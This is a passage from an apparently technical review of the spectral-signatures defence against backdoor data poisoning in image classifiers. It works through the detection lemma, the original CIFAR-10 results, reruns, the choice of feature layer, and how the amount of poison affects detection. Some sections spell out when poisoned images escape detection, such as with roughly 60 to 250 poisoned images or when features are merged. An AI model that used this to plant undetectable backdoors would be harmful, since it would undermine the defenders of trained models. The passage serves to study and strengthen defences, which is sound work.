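Tran and colleagues published measurements that allow such a check for two attacks, one with planes labelled as birds and one with cars labelled as cats. For each attack, they give how far the poison moved the class mean and the three largest singular values with and without the poison. Only the first row of this table comes directly from their paper. The other rows are calculated from their numbers, assuming that 500 of 5,500 images are poisoned and that the singular values are those of the centred feature matrix. Squaring a singular value and dividing by the number of images then gives a variance.

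| | Birds + planes | Cats + cars |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the class mean, ε‖Δ‖ | 6.194 | 7.343 |
| Distance between the group means, ‖Δ‖ | 68 | 81 |
| Variance added by the poison, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² | 384 | 539 |
| Largest variance of the clean class | 285 | 207 |
| Largest variance of the poisoned class | 473 | 645 |
| ‖Δ‖ required by Lemma 3.1 | 137 | 117 |

Neither attack meets the lemma's condition. The planes are half the required distance from the birds, and the cars are about 70% of the required distance from the cats. These are the most generous estimates because they take σ² from the clean class alone, and a larger variance in the poisoned group would increase the required distance. Detection still worked, with Algorithm 1 leaving 7 of the 500 poisoned planes and none of the 500 poisoned cars.

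So the condition is sufficient for detection but not necessary. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) rightly describes it as sufficient. It also says that Tran and colleagues demonstrate that the condition is met in several natural scenarios, but their measurements show that it is not met for these two attacks.

The calculation assumes that there were 500 poisoned images and that the singular values belong to the centred feature matrix. The table of measurements does not state the number of poisoned images, but 250 would not fit this reading of the singular values, because the planes would then add a variance of 767, more than the largest variance in the whole class, which would be 496. The singular values belong to the centred feature matrix according to the text, but to the covariance matrix according to the caption. If the caption is right, the clean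 variances are much larger and both attacks miss the condition by a wider margin, whether there were 250 poisoned images or 500.

The singular values also suggest that the top direction came from the poison. If the poison adds one new direction of large variance, the clean class's top direction should drop to second place, and its variance should shrink to 10/11 of its original value because clean images now make up only that share of the class. This predicts a second-largest variance of 259 for birds and 188 for cats. The measured values are 265 and 193.

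We can also estimate the alignment by replacing the lower bound in the proof with the measured variance along v. If the poisoned features vary no more than the clean ones, v was within 46 degrees of Δ for the birds and 26 degrees for the cats. The two group means were then at least 2.8 standard deviations apart along v for the birds and 5.1 for the cats.

Gaps of this size are too small for Chebyshev's inequality to give a guarantee, because the inequality has to hold for even the worst possible distribution. It ensures that at most 1/11 of a group lies more than 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, but for a normal distribution 1.7 would be enough. If real features have thinner tails than the worst case, which seems likely, detection can succeed well below the lemma's threshold. Diakonikolas and colleagues found their own theory similarly conservative. A direct implementation of the earlier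 filtering algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic cases, and they had to tune its thresholds on data.

### The step that has no proof

The lemma assumes two groups whose means are far apart. It doesn't show that training a network on poisoned data will produce such groups, but the whole defence depends on training doing so. Tran and colleagues found the signal in the raw images too weak to detect, so the defence can't use those instead.

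*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* argues informally that, because the trigger is such a strong clue to the label, training encourages the network to amplify it, and the amplified signal separates the poisoned features from the clean ones. The paper supports this with measurements like those above. It also argues that an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would have to prevent the signature from arising in training, and it presents this as a barrier to designing such attacks. But this is a barrier only if the separation is hard to avoid, and in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* the poisoned and clean features barely separated. The spectral signatures defence found no poisoned images for most of the pairs of classes tested there.

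In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) prove part of what is missing for a single neuron that adds a linear function of the input to a multiple of the square of one feature. On clean data from two normally distributed classes, the best multiple is zero. With poisoned data it is non-zero, and it grows with the share of poisoned examples and with the square of the trigger's strength, so the neuron becomes a detector for the trigger. However, the proof sets the feature to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger, and does not show that training would find that direction. When they also trained the direction by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They leave networks with hidden layers to future work, although a defender takes features from those layers.

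Their result also gives a reason not to infer a large Δ from a successful attack. In their model, if the poison becomes 16 times rarer, the attacker needs a trigger only twice as strong to keep the same attack success rate. For Lemma 3.1 to still guarantee detection, the group means would have to be four times as far apart. The trigger's strength sets the distance between the groups along the neuron's feature, so as poison becomes rarer, an attack can keep working even when the groups are too close together for the lemma to guarantee detection.

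## What did the first experiments show?

No theorem guarantees that training will separate poisoned features from clean ones, so in 2018 the evidence for the method came from experiments. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, a common type of image network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. The triggers were single pixels, small X shapes and small L shapes.

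The experiments used four pairs of classes picked by hand (planes labelled as birds, cars as cats, cats as dogs, horses as deer) and four picked at random (cars as dogs, ships as frogs, trucks as birds, cats as horses). The triggers generated for each pair had a random shape, position and colour. The experiments also tested the two triggers illustrated in the paper, a grey pixel on planes and the brown pixel on cars. Each attack added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a target class of 5,000.

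Two choices favoured the defence. The paper mentions no value for the defender's bound on the number of poisoned images other than the true number, so the tests seem to assume that the defender guessed that number exactly. The features came from the layer that had allowed the defence to remove the most poison on average, and a real defender could not have known which layer that was.

### Results on the small ResNet

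This table lists the eight attacks in the paper's main results. The last column shows the share of triggered images that a network trained on clean data puts in the target class.

| Attack | Left of 250 poisoned | Attack success, before → after | Left of 500 poisoned | Attack success, before → after | Clean-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes as birds | 57 | 74.2% → 2.0% | 7 | 89.8% → 1.5% | 1.2% |
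| Cars as cats | 24 | 83.3% → 0.2% | 0 | 92.0% → 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Cars as dogs | 7 | 89.8% → 0.0% | 1 | 94.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cats as horses | 0 | 99.8% → 1.0% | 0 | 99.8% → 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Dogs as cats | 0 | 98.6% → 8.3% | 0 | 99.1% → 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Horses as deer | 0 | 99.3% → 1.1% | 0 | 99.9% → 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Ships as frogs | 10 | 88.8% → 0.1% | 3 | 93.7% → 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Trucks as birds | 0 | 97.9% → 0.0% | 0 | 99.3% → 0.5% | 0.0% |

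In nine of the 16 runs, the method deleted every poisoned image. The worst result was for planes labelled as birds, where 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, but the retrained network still classified only 20 of the 1,000 triggered planes as birds, compared with 12 for the network trained on clean data. So the method can disable a backdoor without deleting every poisoned image, at least for a fairly weak one-pixel trigger.

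The non-zero rates in the last column come from ordinary classification mistakes. The 8% rate almost certainly comes from dogs that the network misclassifies as cats. The paper's text describes this pair as cats labelled as dogs, but the results contain two attacks with cat as the target and only one with dog, so the text probably reverses the order.

Retraining on the reduced dataset did not noticeably harm accuracy on clean test images. The retrained networks in the table classified between 92.2% and 93.0% of these images correctly, compared with 92.67% for the network trained on clean data.

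An appendix extends the results to 18 triggers, each tested with 250 and 500 poisoned images. With 250, the method left 116 of 4,500 poisoned images in the data, or 2.6%. With 500, it left 19 of 9,000, or 0.2%. Of the 116 images left in the runs with 250, 113 came from six runs in which the network had learned the backdoor less well, with an attack success rate below 90%. This fits the informal argument that a network separates the poisoned features because it has learned to rely on the trigger. Poisoned images are therefore harder to remove when the backdoor is weakly learned, though such a backdoor does less damage.

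Tran and colleagues say that their method brings attack success to within 1% of the clean-trained rate. The appendix contains one exception, an attack with deer as the target, in which the retrained network misclassified 2.6% of triggered images, compared with 1.1% for the clean-trained network. Only one poisoned image was left in that run, so the gap of 15 images in 1,000 probably reflects variation between training runs rather than a surviving backdoor. The paper reports no repeated runs of the same attack, which would show how large this variation is.

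Tran and colleagues also compared the outlier score with simpler statistics on a class of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. Positions along the top singular vector separated the two groups adequately, but positions along a random direction did not. The lengths of the feature vectors differed somewhat between the groups but overlapped heavily. The researchers also tried several existing defences from robust optimisation, which aim to protect a model's overall accuracy, but these could not reliably detect the poison.

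### Are 250 images enough for the attack?

The paper contains conflicting statements about how much poisoned data a working backdoor needs. Tran and colleagues first say that 250 images, or 5% of a class, are enough, citing the plane and the car with one altered pixel as examples. Later they say that 5% was not enough for those two examples, but 10% was. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, quoted both sentences and called them a contradiction. The reviewer also asked them to replace the word "watermark" with "backdoor". They made that change in the second sentence, but the published version still contains both claims.

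The success rates explain most of the conflict. Tran and colleagues count a backdoor as successfully planted if it works on at least about 90% of triggered images. With 250 poisoned images, the grey pixel fell short at 74.2% and the brown pixel at 83.3%. With 500, they reached 89.8% and 92.0%. But twelve of the 18 triggers in the appendix passed 90% with 250 images, so the first statement holds for most triggers, though not for the two chosen to illustrate it.

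The definition also matters for the defence. Tran and colleagues report that they repeated the experiments with other random triggers and got similar results whenever the attack's success rate had reached about 90%. This leaves out the weaker attacks, where the method left the most poison, although an attack that fools a classifier three times out of four would still be useful to an attacker.

### A second network

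The appendix also has results for VGG, an older network design without the additive blocks of a ResNet. These tests used 500 poisoned images because 250 were often too few to plant the backdoor. The method removed all the poison for 13 of the 18 triggers and left 47 of the 9,000 poisoned images. Again, most of these (44 of the 47) came from the three attacks with success rates below 90%.

Two of those three rows probably contain a copying error. For the planes labelled as birds, with 23 poisoned images left, the appendix gives the retrained VGG network a clean accuracy of 92.64% and an attack success rate of 2.00%. For the cars labelled as cats, with 12 left, it gives 92.24% and 0.20%. Both pairs of numbers match those for the ResNet with 250 poisoned images. The clean accuracies also look out of place, because none of the other VGG results after retraining is below 92.95%. If these are copies,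 the paper doesn't show whether 23 or 12 remaining images were enough to restore the backdoor in a VGG network. In the other 16 attacks, the success rate after retraining was at most 0.4 points above the clean-trained rate.

The VGG results are some evidence that the method does not depend on one architecture, but both networks learned from the same 50,000 small photographs. The method was less successful in later reruns on other data. In *PiDAn* (2022), for example, it removed less than half of the poisoned images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and less than 30% from a set of traffic signs.

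### Could an ordinary class look poisoned?

The main objection in the reviews of Tran and colleagues' paper concerns classes that contain natural subgroups, such as a "mammals" class that might include bears, dogs and cats. The method looks for a group whose mean differs from that of the rest of the class, and a natural subgroup can fit that description just as poison can. The top singular vector could then follow the natural division and miss the poison, or the method could delete a legitimate subgroup.

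Two of the four reviewers asked for experiments on this, and one was still not satisfied after reading the rebuttal. That reviewer argued that dogs are a class with high variance, not one with separate subgroups, because other breeds fill the gap between Great Danes and chihuahuas. The same reviewer complained that nobody had tested the defence against an attacker trying to evade it, and rated the paper just below the threshold for acceptance, but the conference accepted it.

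The published version includes a test with subgroups. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and ran 16 attacks. Eight used cars labelled as pets as the poison, and the other eight used pets labelled as cars. The method left at most six poisoned images in any run, and the attack success rate after retraining never exceeded 0.3%.

Only the first eight runs address the objection, because only in those runs does the target class contain two kinds of clean image. In the other eight, the clean images in the target class are all cars, and the poison is mixed instead. The defence removed every poisoned image in each of the first eight runs.

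A class split equally between cats and dogs is a severe test of whether a natural division can hide the poison. By the formula from the lemma's proof, a subgroup that makes up a share p of a class, at a distance d from the rest, adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance in its direction. This is largest when p is one half, so two equal groups add about 5.5 times as much variance as a poisoned group that makes up 4.8% of the class at the same distance. All else being equal, the natural division determines the top singular vector unless the poison is at least 2.3 times as far from the pets as the cats are from the dogs.

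But cats and dogs are an easy pair to merge. The 8% error rate above suggests that even a network trained to tell them apart often confuses them, and when both are labelled "pets", the training no longer rewards separating them. Tran and colleagues describe the merged class as having more variance but report no measurements of its features, so it isn't clear that the two groups were far apart in the layer they used. A class that combined frogs and trucks would have been more informative.

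A test with equal groups also can't show whether the method would mistake a natural subgroup for poison, because the class mean lies halfway between the groups and neither stands out. The centre of a subgroup that makes up 5% of a class is 19 times as far from the class mean as the centre of the other 95%, so its squared score along the line between the two centres is 361 times as high. Algorithm 1 can't distinguish such a subgroup from poison. The pets experiment therefore answers only half of the objection, and only for one merged class.

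Tran and colleagues don't report which clean images the method deletes, which a fuller test would record. Overall accuracy would not reveal the loss of a small subgroup, because that subgroup is also a small part of the test set. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn that backdoor defences may mistake harmless differences between subgroups for an attack. They recommend checking false positives within each subgroup, because a screening rule can remove a disproportionate share of an unusual but legitimate subgroup.

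CIFAR-10 is also unusual in that its classes are all the same size. In tests on handwritten digits, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, made one class larger than the others and used it as the target. They compared three defences, including activation clustering, which divides the features of each class into two clusters and looks for poison in one of them. It caught 61.8% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the others, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to relying on statistics computed over whole classes. Spectral signatures also relies on such statistics, but this comparison did not include it, and unequal class sizes are a different problem from subgroups within a class.

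### Is a trigger different from a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues take the objection further, arguing that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature. Mądry co-authored both this paper and the one that introduced the original method.

In their first example of an attack, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to classify any picture with a hat added to it as a cat. But a dataset could also contain correctly labelled photographs of cats in hats without any attacker being involved.

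In Khaddaj and colleagues' second example, the attacker doesn't change the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make a network choose that class. They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made networks more likely to classify them as deer. If only some of the deer in the training set have antlers, then antlers, like a trigger, are a feature that part of a class shares and that is strongly tied to its label.

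Robust statistics avoids this difficulty by assuming something about the clean data, such as a limit on its variance. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that such assumptions have little basis for image datasets, because almost no formal description exists of how those datasets are distributed. In their view, every defence has to assume something, and methods that look for outliers in a network's features assume that the poison is separate from the clean examples there. An attacker who knows this can try to design poison whose features are hard to separate from those of clean examples.

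*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about detectors that only have to decide whether a dataset contains a backdoor and are given the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every such detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack. If the number is finite, the training set has to grow roughly with the square root of that number for detection to work. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the required number of training examples would have about 3,700 digits.

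These arguments rule out a detector that works against every attack on every dataset, but not one that works against common attacks on ordinary photographs, as Pichler and colleagues acknowledge. The poisoned images in the 2018 attacks also have wrong labels, unlike the cats in hats, but Algorithm 1 doesn't use this difference. It uses only the features, so it would delete 250 cats in hats just as it would delete 250 mislabelled cars if their features lay equally far out.

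Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the network's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. They reason that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the trigger. To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 networks per attack, each on a random subset of the data.

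The assumption initially failed in one of their eight settings, where they had poisoned 5% of the dataset. Random halves of that dataset already contained so many triggers that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% fixed this. Their defence then restored nearly normal accuracy on triggered images in all eight settings, while their own version of spectral signatures left the backdoor largely working in three of the four attacks that used wrong labels.

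## Which layer should the features come from?

Algorithm 1 can run on any list of numbers that describes an image, including its raw pixels. Using pixels would avoid the first of the two training runs, but it doesn't work. When Tran and colleagues compared the outlier score with simpler statistics, they also tested every measure on the raw pixels of the same 5,500 images, 500 of them poisoned. Even the top singular vector failed to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones using pixels.

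A rough calculation shows why the defence fails on raw pixels. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a one-pixel trigger changes three values by at most 1 each, so it separates the group means by a squared distance of at most 3. By the formula from the lemma's proof, 500 poisoned images then add at most 0.25 to the variance in any direction. Ordinary differences in brightness add far more: if average brightness varies between clean images with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the variance along the direction that brightens all 3,072 values together is 3,072 × 0.1², or about 31.

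Networks usually train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image, which also moves the trigger. Hayase and colleagues count up to 162 possible positions for a single pixel under the usual CIFAR-10 settings, or about 16% of the image. This movement could blur a signal in the pixels, but Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak even without the flips and shifts.

### Why training separates the poison

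Qi and colleagues describe two explanations, which they treat as complementary rules of thumb. The first is a version of Tran and colleagues' argument, in which the network amplifies the trigger until it outweighs everything else in the picture. The second is that the network learns two almost unrelated tasks. It recognises real cats by their appearance and poisoned cars by the trigger alone, so the two groups need not have similar features.

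The two explanations suggest different choices of layer. If the network amplifies the trigger a little in each layer, the gap should keep growing, and a late layer should be best. If the network uses a shortcut, the gap should appear where it first detects the trigger, which could be early for a single-pixel trigger, and then shrink as the two routes join to produce the same output. The best layer would then be before the routes join, and would depend on the trigger.

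Poisoned and clean images can have separate features right up to the last layer, although the output doesn't require it. In the small ResNet from the 2018 experiments, the last layer turns 64 features into ten class scores, and the predicted probabilities depend only on the nine independent differences between those scores. Two images can therefore differ in the other 55 directions and still get identical predictions.

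### A choice the defender can't copy

That ResNet has 15 blocks, called residual units. Tran and colleagues report that the method removed the backdoor when applied to many of the later layers. They chose the second-to-last unit because it removed the most poison. This fits either explanation. They give no results for the other layers, so we don't know how much less poison the method would remove at a neighbouring one.

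A defender can't choose a layer this way, because it requires knowing which images are poisoned. The choice matters little if many layers work about equally well, but a defender can't check whether they do on a new dataset either.

A defender could plant a practice backdoor with a known trigger and pick the layer that exposes it best, but this helps only if the attacker's trigger shows up in the same layer. Another option is a score that requires no knowledge of the poison. Hayase and colleagues use one such score, the average QUE score, to guess the target class. It might also help to rank layers, but they take all their features from one place in the network.

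Their results suggest that this layer is sometimes the wrong choice. For some other pairs of source and target classes, none of the three defences they compared worked well. They suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned features before the second-to-last residual block. Running the defences on earlier layers for the same pairs would test this, but they leave it to future research.

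### Flattening or averaging a layer

After choosing a layer, a defender must still decide how to turn its output into a list of numbers. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which measures how strongly one learned pattern appears at every position on a grid. The second-to-last unit of the small ResNet has 64 channels and an 8 × 8 grid. Hayase and colleagues flatten this output, keeping every value, to get 4,096 features. Tamang flattens a layer with 128 channels and gets 8,192.

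The alternative is to average each channel over the grid, which leaves 64 or 128 numbers. Qi and colleagues use the input to the last linear layer, which in a ResNet comes after this averaging. Published tests of the method can therefore use different features as well as different removal budgets.

Averaging a channel over its grid positions can hide a trigger. Suppose the channel responds to the trigger at only one of 64 positions, and its values for clean images vary independently across positions. Averaging divides the response by 64 but the standard deviation of the clean values by only 8, so the gap between poisoned and clean images, measured in standard deviations, shrinks to an eighth. If the channel responds equally at every position, averaging loses nothing. Units in late layers respond to large parts of the image, so the real loss is probably much less than eightfold.

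Flattening creates a different problem, because a class may have fewer examples than features. After centring, 5,000 images can vary in at most 4,999 directions, so at least 3,193 of Tamang's 8,192 directions have no variance. The algorithm still returns a top singular vector v, but v depends more on chance.

Random matrix theory gives the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose a class has n images and d independent, normally distributed features. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the largest variance in the sample is about (1 + √(d/n))². Tightly grouped poison can shift v towards itself only if the variance it adds, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², exceeds √(d/n). This table applies both formulas to a class of 5,250 images, 250 of them poisoned.

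| Number of features | Largest variance produced by chance | Smallest detectable gap between the group means |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.2 | 1.6 standard deviations |
| 128 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 4,096 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 8,192 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

If the gap between the groups is smaller than the one in the last column, v carries almost no information about where the poison is. A trigger response spread over the whole grid that puts the groups three standard deviations apart would affect v after averaging but not after flattening.

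A single unusual image can also determine the direction of v when there are many features. With 4,096 features, a clean image three times as far from the mean as usual adds 9 × 4,096 / 5,250, or 7.0, to the variance in its own direction, which is about twice what chance produces. With 64 features, such an image adds only 0.11.

Real features are correlated, and most of their variance lies in fewer directions than in this model, so chance matters less and genuine differences among clean images matter more. Hayase and colleagues found that Algorithm 1 can work on 4,096 features when there is enough poison.

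SPECTRE is more sensitive to the number of features because it estimates the whole covariance matrix of the clean data. The theory behind that estimate requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, which would be billions here. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the k directions with the most variance, but no single k worked for every attack. It needed a k of at most 55 against one attack with 500 poisoned images, and at least 85 against another with 31.

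Across their attacks, fixing k at 20 removed 76.5% of the poison on average and fixing it at 100 removed 86.8%, but each setting removed 4% or less in its worst case. Choosing k separately for each attack, by the average QUE score, removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% at worst. Algorithm 1 is especially unlikely to catch the attack with 31 images, because it uses only the first direction and a defender has to keep 85 to catch that poison.

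### How far does the best layer move?

The evidence on this is limited, because the most detailed layer-by-layer measurements come from a different detector. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) average the features of known clean images in a class to find the class's centre. They then flag a new input if the angle between its features and that centre is too large. They tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using one layer at a time. The table shows the share of triggered inputs caught for two attacks: WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, and IAD, which gives each image its own trigger.

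| Layer | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.4% |

Layer 8 is best for both attacks. Using the layer just before or after it is worse by at least 29 percentage points for WaNet, but by at most 11 for IAD. Across six attacks and four combinations of dataset and network, the gap in average angle usually peaked in the second half of the network, and often before the last feature layer.

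The gap in the middle layers may have little to do with the trigger, even though the collapse at layer 10 looks like two routes joining, as the shortcut explanation would suggest. Jebreel and colleagues observe that clean images approach the centre of the class first, while triggered images stay away until the backdoor takes effect. Until then, a triggered car may stand out from the cats simply because it still looks like a car.

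This would matter for Algorithm 1, which needs the poisoned images to differ from the clean ones in a shared direction. If the poisoned images are all cars, their content may provide that direction, but if the attacker draws them from every class, their content varies in many directions, and v may separate them from the clean images only in a layer where the trigger dominates. The best layer for measuring angles could therefore be the wrong one for spectral signatures. Jebreel and colleagues also tested inputs to a finished model, whereas Algorithm 1 examines images the network was trained to fit.

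A failure at a late layer also doesn't prove that the features of poisoned and clean inputs have merged there. SCAn, a detector that checks whether a class is better described as two groups, normally uses the features just before the fully connected layers. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, it caught 98.6% of the WaNet inputs and wrongly flagged 1.1% of clean ones.

The usual layer did much worse on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, Jebreel and colleagues used MobileNetV2 and a small square trigger. Activation clustering caught 0.3% of triggered inputs with features from the usual layer and 96.3% with features from the layers they selected. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it caught 99.5% with features from the usual layer, though it also flagged 31% of clean inputs. Both the dataset and the network changed, so the comparison can't show which one caused the useful layer to change.

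Jebreel and colleagues choose layers by finding the one with the largest jump in how closely clean images align with the centre of their class, then using that layer and the two before it. This method needs no poisoned images, but it does need images known to be clean, which the defender in Tran and colleagues' threat model lacks. The suspect data might serve instead, since a class with 5% contamination is mostly clean, but Jebreel and colleagues do not try this.

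Another approach is to use features from every hidden layer. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *FLARE* that the layers that separate poisoned images from clean ones vary with the type of attack, especially when the attacker relabels every class as the next one or assigns wrong labels at random. Their detector takes one unusually high or low value from each channel in each hidden layer, joins these values into one vector per image, and looks for a compact cluster.

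FLARE uses every layer, but its detection was unreliable in later tests by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*. Of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, it caught at least 97% of the poison in four, 88% in one and at most 7% in the other seven. With 1% of the dataset poisoned by a BadNets attack, it caught 7% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and all of it on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. FLARE differs from Algorithm 1 in much more than the layers it uses, so these failures may come from its clustering rather than its choice of layers.

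Yang and colleagues' detector, SCR, uses one fixed late layer and caught at least 98% of the poison in every attack in their main comparison. It uses 30 images per class that are known to be clean, rebuilds each suspect image's features as a weighted average of those clean images' features, and looks for a shared pattern in what is left over. In one CIFAR-10 attack that poisoned 10% of the target class, clean and poisoned images overlapped in a plot along two principal directions, yet SCR caught every poisoned image using the same layer. The late layer still contained the information needed to find the poison, so changing layers is not always the right fix when the top direction fails.

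A defender without clean images could score several layers and delete every image that ranks high in any of them. This takes no extra training, but it can delete many more images. If the defender removes 375 images per class from each of three layers, CIFAR-10 could lose up to 1,125 images per class. Defenders of models trained on source code face a similar choice among encoders, the networks that turn code into features. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that the better encoder depends on the trigger.

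## How does the amount of poison change the result?

The method can fail when the target class contains too little poison or too much. If there is too little, the top singular vector v captures differences among the clean examples. If there is too much, v points toward the poisoned examples, but the clean examples lie about as far from the class mean as the poisoned ones, so their outlier scores are about as high.

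### Fewer than 500 poisoned images

Hayase and colleagues reran the original method on CIFAR-10. The poisoned images were trucks labelled as deer, with a one-pixel trigger. In each run, they deleted 1.5 times as many images from the deer class as had been poisoned.

| Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images deleted | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% |
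| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |

So there is a range, from roughly 60 to 250 poisoned images, in which the attack works and the defence doesn't.

When 125 images were poisoned, the method deleted 187 images, all of them clean. Deleting 187 images at random would have caught four or five poisoned ones. The trucks must therefore lie closer to the middle of the class along v than many of the deer. This makes sense if v reflects a way that deer pictures differ from each other, since the trucks may hardly vary in that respect.

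The attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after this failed cleaning. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of clean images, but the deletion raised the poisoned share of the data only from 2.4% to 2.5%, and each success rate comes from a single training run. When they used activation clustering instead, which removed 11 of the 125 poisoned images, the retrained network reached 84%, so the original 63% may have been unusually low. In six other pairs of classes they tested, spectral signatures deleted at most three of 125 poisoned images. Attack success then rose by at most half a percentage point, and in one case it fell by nine points. A failed cleaning clearly leaves the backdoor in place, but there is little evidence that it strengthens it.

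### Nine other pairs of classes

The results for these other pairs show how much the outcome depends on the classes involved. Before cleaning, every attack with 500 poisoned images succeeded at least 95% of the time.

| Attack | Deleted of 500 | Attack success after | Deleted of 125 | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships as frogs | 491 | 0.1% | 0 | 89% |
| Cats as ships | 491 | 0.4% | 0 | 94% |
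| Horses as planes | 459 | 4% | 1 | 88% |
| Dogs as cats | 423 | 36% | 10 | 88% |
| Birds as dogs | 417 | 68% | 94 | 2% |
| Planes as trucks | 397 | 66% | 3 | 87% |
| Deer as cars | 283 | 99% | 0 | 96% |
| Frogs as birds | 262 | 98% | 15 | 95% |
| Cars as horses | 195 | 93% | 0 | 67% |

Even 500 poisoned images were not enough for reliable cleaning. The method disabled the backdoor for only three of these nine pairs. With 125, it worked for one pair, birds labelled as dogs. (The "before" figures for that pair are identical to those for cars labelled as horses in all four settings tested, so one set is probably a copying error. This doesn't affect the figures in the table.)

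The number of poisoned images left in the training data predicts attack success after retraining better than the share deleted. Across all one-pixel runs, the attack success rate was below 5% whenever at most 41 poisoned images remained, and at least 36% whenever 62 or more remained. For birds labelled as dogs, the method deleted 83% of 500 poisoned images, but the 83 that remained were enough for a success rate of 68%. Deleting a large share of the poison may therefore not stop the attack if there was a lot to begin with.

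The amount of poison needed to keep a backdoor working depends on the trigger and the classes. In the 2018 experiments, the 57 plane images left in the bird class were not enough.

### Why the 2018 results were better

With 250 poisoned images, the defence never left more than 57 in the data in Tran and colleagues' experiments, but it left 147 in Hayase and colleagues' experiment. This difference is surprising because Hayase and colleagues set out to reproduce the earlier experiments, using the same type of network, the same multiplier of 1.5 and one of the same trigger pixels.

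Some of the gap probably comes from the triggers. Some of the 2018 triggers were X or L shapes, which change several pixels, and the single grey and brown pixels left more poison behind than any other trigger. The choice of classes also matters. When only the classes change in the table above, the number deleted rises from 195 to 491. None of the 2018 attacks used trucks labelled as deer.

Both papers tested two of the same pairs with 500 poisoned images. For ships labelled as frogs, Tran and colleagues left at most 3 poisoned images and Hayase and colleagues left 9. For dogs labelled as cats, Tran and colleagues left at most 4 and Hayase and colleagues left 77. The papers used different triggers, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the differences.

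The choice of layer may also have improved the 2018 results, because Tran and colleagues chose it by how well it worked on their own attacks. Hayase and colleagues took features from the same part of the network, but their attacks had played no role in choosing it. Their results are probably closer to what a defender should expect from a one-pixel trigger.

### Why a small amount of poison escapes

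The poison adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line between the clean and poisoned means. When ε is small, this is roughly proportional to ε, so halving the poison nearly halves the added variance. The variance among the clean images stays about the same, so it exceeds what the poison adds once ε is small enough.

We can estimate where this happens from the 2018 measurements. With 500 poisoned images, the group means were about 68 apart for planes labelled as birds and 81 apart for cars labelled as cats. For the table, we assume these distances stay the same as the number of poisoned images falls.

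| Poisoned images | Variance added by planes among birds | Variance added by cars among cats |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 384 | 539 |
| 250 | 210 | 296 |
| 125 | 110 | 155 |
| 62 | 56 | 79 |
| *Largest variance of the clean class* | *285* | *207* |

On this estimate, 250 planes add a variance of 210, less than the roughly 270 that the birds have in their own top direction once they share the class with the planes. Yet the method found 193 of the 250 planes, so the comparison must be incomplete. It leaves out how much images within each group vary along the line between the means. With 500 planes, the largest variance in the class was 473, of which the planes added 384, so this ordinary variation was at most about 90. Adding that to 210 gives at most about 300 for 250 planes. This is close to the birds' 270, which fits the finding that the method caught most of the planes but missed 57.

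The same calculation suggests that the top direction is no longer aligned mainly with the poison when there are fewer than about 220 poisoned plane images or 80 poisoned car images. Both thresholds are probably too low, because a network trained on less poison learns the trigger less well, which brings the means closer together than the estimate assumes. The thresholds differ nearly threefold, so the number of poisoned images needed for detection depends on the attack.

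### When half the class is poisoned

Tamang tested much larger amounts of poison, altering 1%, 5% and 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square near the bottom right corner, and the target class was planes. Tamang trained five networks at each level and measured how well the outlier scores ranked the images, but did not delete any images.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

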